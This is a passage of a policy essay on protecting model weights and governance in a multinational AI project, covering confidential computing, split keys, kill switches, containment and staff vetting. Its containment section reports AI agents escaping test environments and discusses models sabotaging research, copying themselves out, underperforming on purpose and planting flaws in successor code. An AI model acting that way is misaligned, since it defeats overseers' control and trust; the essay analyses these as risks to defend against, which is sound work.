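Chips need a model's weights in readable form to run it. If six founders combined their parts of the key to unlock a model for one day's work, a complete, readable copy of the weights would be in the memory of machines in one country. Whoever controlled those machines might be able to save that copy, and dividing the key would then no longer protect the weights.

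The remedy is hardware that protects the weights even from its own operator. With *confidential computing*, a chip decrypts the weights internally, blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory, and lets outsiders verify which software it is running. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, though it was not ready for production use in 2024.

Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of a separate processor to keep their memory private, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. A host state that seized the building could take the chips to its own laboratories and open them. Current designs also cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights. New security features take years to develop, so the project would have to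 agree on them with chipmakers long before it needed them.

Splitting the encryption key protects stored weights well today. It would protect a running model only if the host state couldn't break the hardware's security.

### If one member can stop everything

In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding state have access to the kill switches, but the plan does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a project in which the United States had invested hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be valuable if an American president tried to take over the project. But any founder could also threaten to stop work over an unrelated dispute, and a hacker would only need to break into the least secure of nine government systems. If a rival were close behind, even a false alarm could shrink the project's lead.

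Requiring all nine to agree to stop the project would be worse, since the United States could then refuse to stop its own takeover. A better arrangement would make the project easier to stop than to restart, because a mistaken pause can be reversed. For instance, any founder might be able to pause the work for a few days but would need the support of three others to extend the pause.

The divided key could serve the same purpose. Chips could erase the key after a week unless six founders renewed their permission, so any four could stop the project by doing nothing. This would be harder for the host to defeat than a switch that depends on a stop signal. Soldiers could block the signal by cutting the cable, but that would also block the renewals, and the chips would then erase the key. Both methods assume that the chips resist tampering and that the host has not already copied the weights.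 If the network were isolated, officials would have to bring each renewal in by hand.

### Keeping the project's own AI contained

In 2026, AI agents at several companies left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Scientists including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio responded with an open letter on 13 October. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports 499 by 19 October.

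The letter calls on organisations that develop, use or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately and to keep such models off the internet at first. An international body would set standards for models that need more access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a record of them, and the reports would eventually become public. According to InfoCom, the letter also says that decisions about what a connected model may do should take into account how hard its behaviour is to predict.

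Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. CNA reports his view that the incidents mainly show engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. The letter is partly consistent with that view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes its description of some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun and the signatories disagree more about future systems than about what went wrong. Even if LeCun is right, such failures would still matter to an exclusive project, because its safety would depend on the same kind of engineering.

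All the incidents that Biometric Update describes happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a project that never released a model would still face this danger. SL5's isolated network would help by making it harder for an AI to get out as well as for a spy to get in. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against spies to cover much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to AI.

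Isolation would be much less useful against an AI that stayed inside and did its work badly on purpose. In the draft standard, models at such laboratories are expected to design and run research experiments. If one of them also wrote code for training its successor, reviewers would have to find any flaw it had planted in that code. They might use other AI systems to help, but those could be fooled too.

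The letter's standards are meant for many developers, who could learn from each other's failures. An exclusive project would have no other developers to learn from, so it would have even more reason to publish its own failures. A body independent of the project would need to keep the record of them, or the project would decide which failures counted.

### One vault or five

An invented example shows how much safer from theft a single site could be. Suppose that each of five companies has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing its weights to a foreign state, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is

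1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 per cent.

A single site would be safer than the companies combined as long as its own risk stayed below 23 per cent, more than four times the risk at each company. It would attract spies who would otherwise divide their efforts among the companies, but it could also hire the best security staff and spend more on its one building than governments would ever spend on each of five. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the companies use many of the same chips and programs, so their risks are not fully independent.

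A theft from the single site would do more harm, however, than a theft from one of five companies that were already close rivals. A state that robbed the exclusive project would catch up with the only frontier developer, which would lose its lead and with it the time to pause if a model proved dangerous. The host state could also take control of the most advanced AI by seizing just one organisation. Encrypted backups in other countries would at least protect the project against a fire or a bomb.

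The case for one site therefore depends on reaching a level of security that no laboratory has today. A single project would probably be safer from theft at SL5, but the leading companies seem to be at SL3, where a leading state could be expected to break in and would find everything in one place.

### Vetting people from nine countries

SL5 is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. If the United States and China both joined the project, it would have to employ people from the countries it most needed to guard against. RAND's list of threats includes job applicants placed by a rival, bribery, and access the organisation itself has approved. A treaty might entitle member states to some of that access.

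Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of clearance, with interviews of applicants and their references at the top. They describe this as the closest private companies can come to government vetting, and are unsure that it is enough. Vetting would be even harder for an international project, which would have to rely on each applicant's home government to share records and answer honestly. At Los Alamos, the Americans accepted British assurances about Fuchs, although British security officers had seen reports that he was a communist. Urenco's partners depended on Dutch checks when Khan worked with their centrifuge designs. In Forethought's plan, the four founders outside the Five Eyes would need new arrangements for sharing vetting information with the other five and with each other.

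Distrust also increases the number of people inside. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, though others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Suppose that each founder wanted one of its own people on duty at all times. A post staffed around the clock needs about five employees, so nine founders would need

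9 × 5 = 45 people

before the project had hired a single researcher. These observers would not need permission to copy anything. Under the draft standard, though, they would need the highest clearance to enter the secure area without an escort.

One clear advantage of a multinational staff is that the project could always pair people from different countries to meet the draft's requirement that two people be present. A spy would then need an accomplice who was loyal to another government, or willing to betray it.

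Most researchers could also work with a model through software that prevents copying, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. The project could then employ people of many nationalities while giving only a small group direct access. But the draft standard lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, among the tasks that need direct access to the weights. Member states would want their own experts to do this work, since it might reveal whether the AI had a hidden loyalty to the host.
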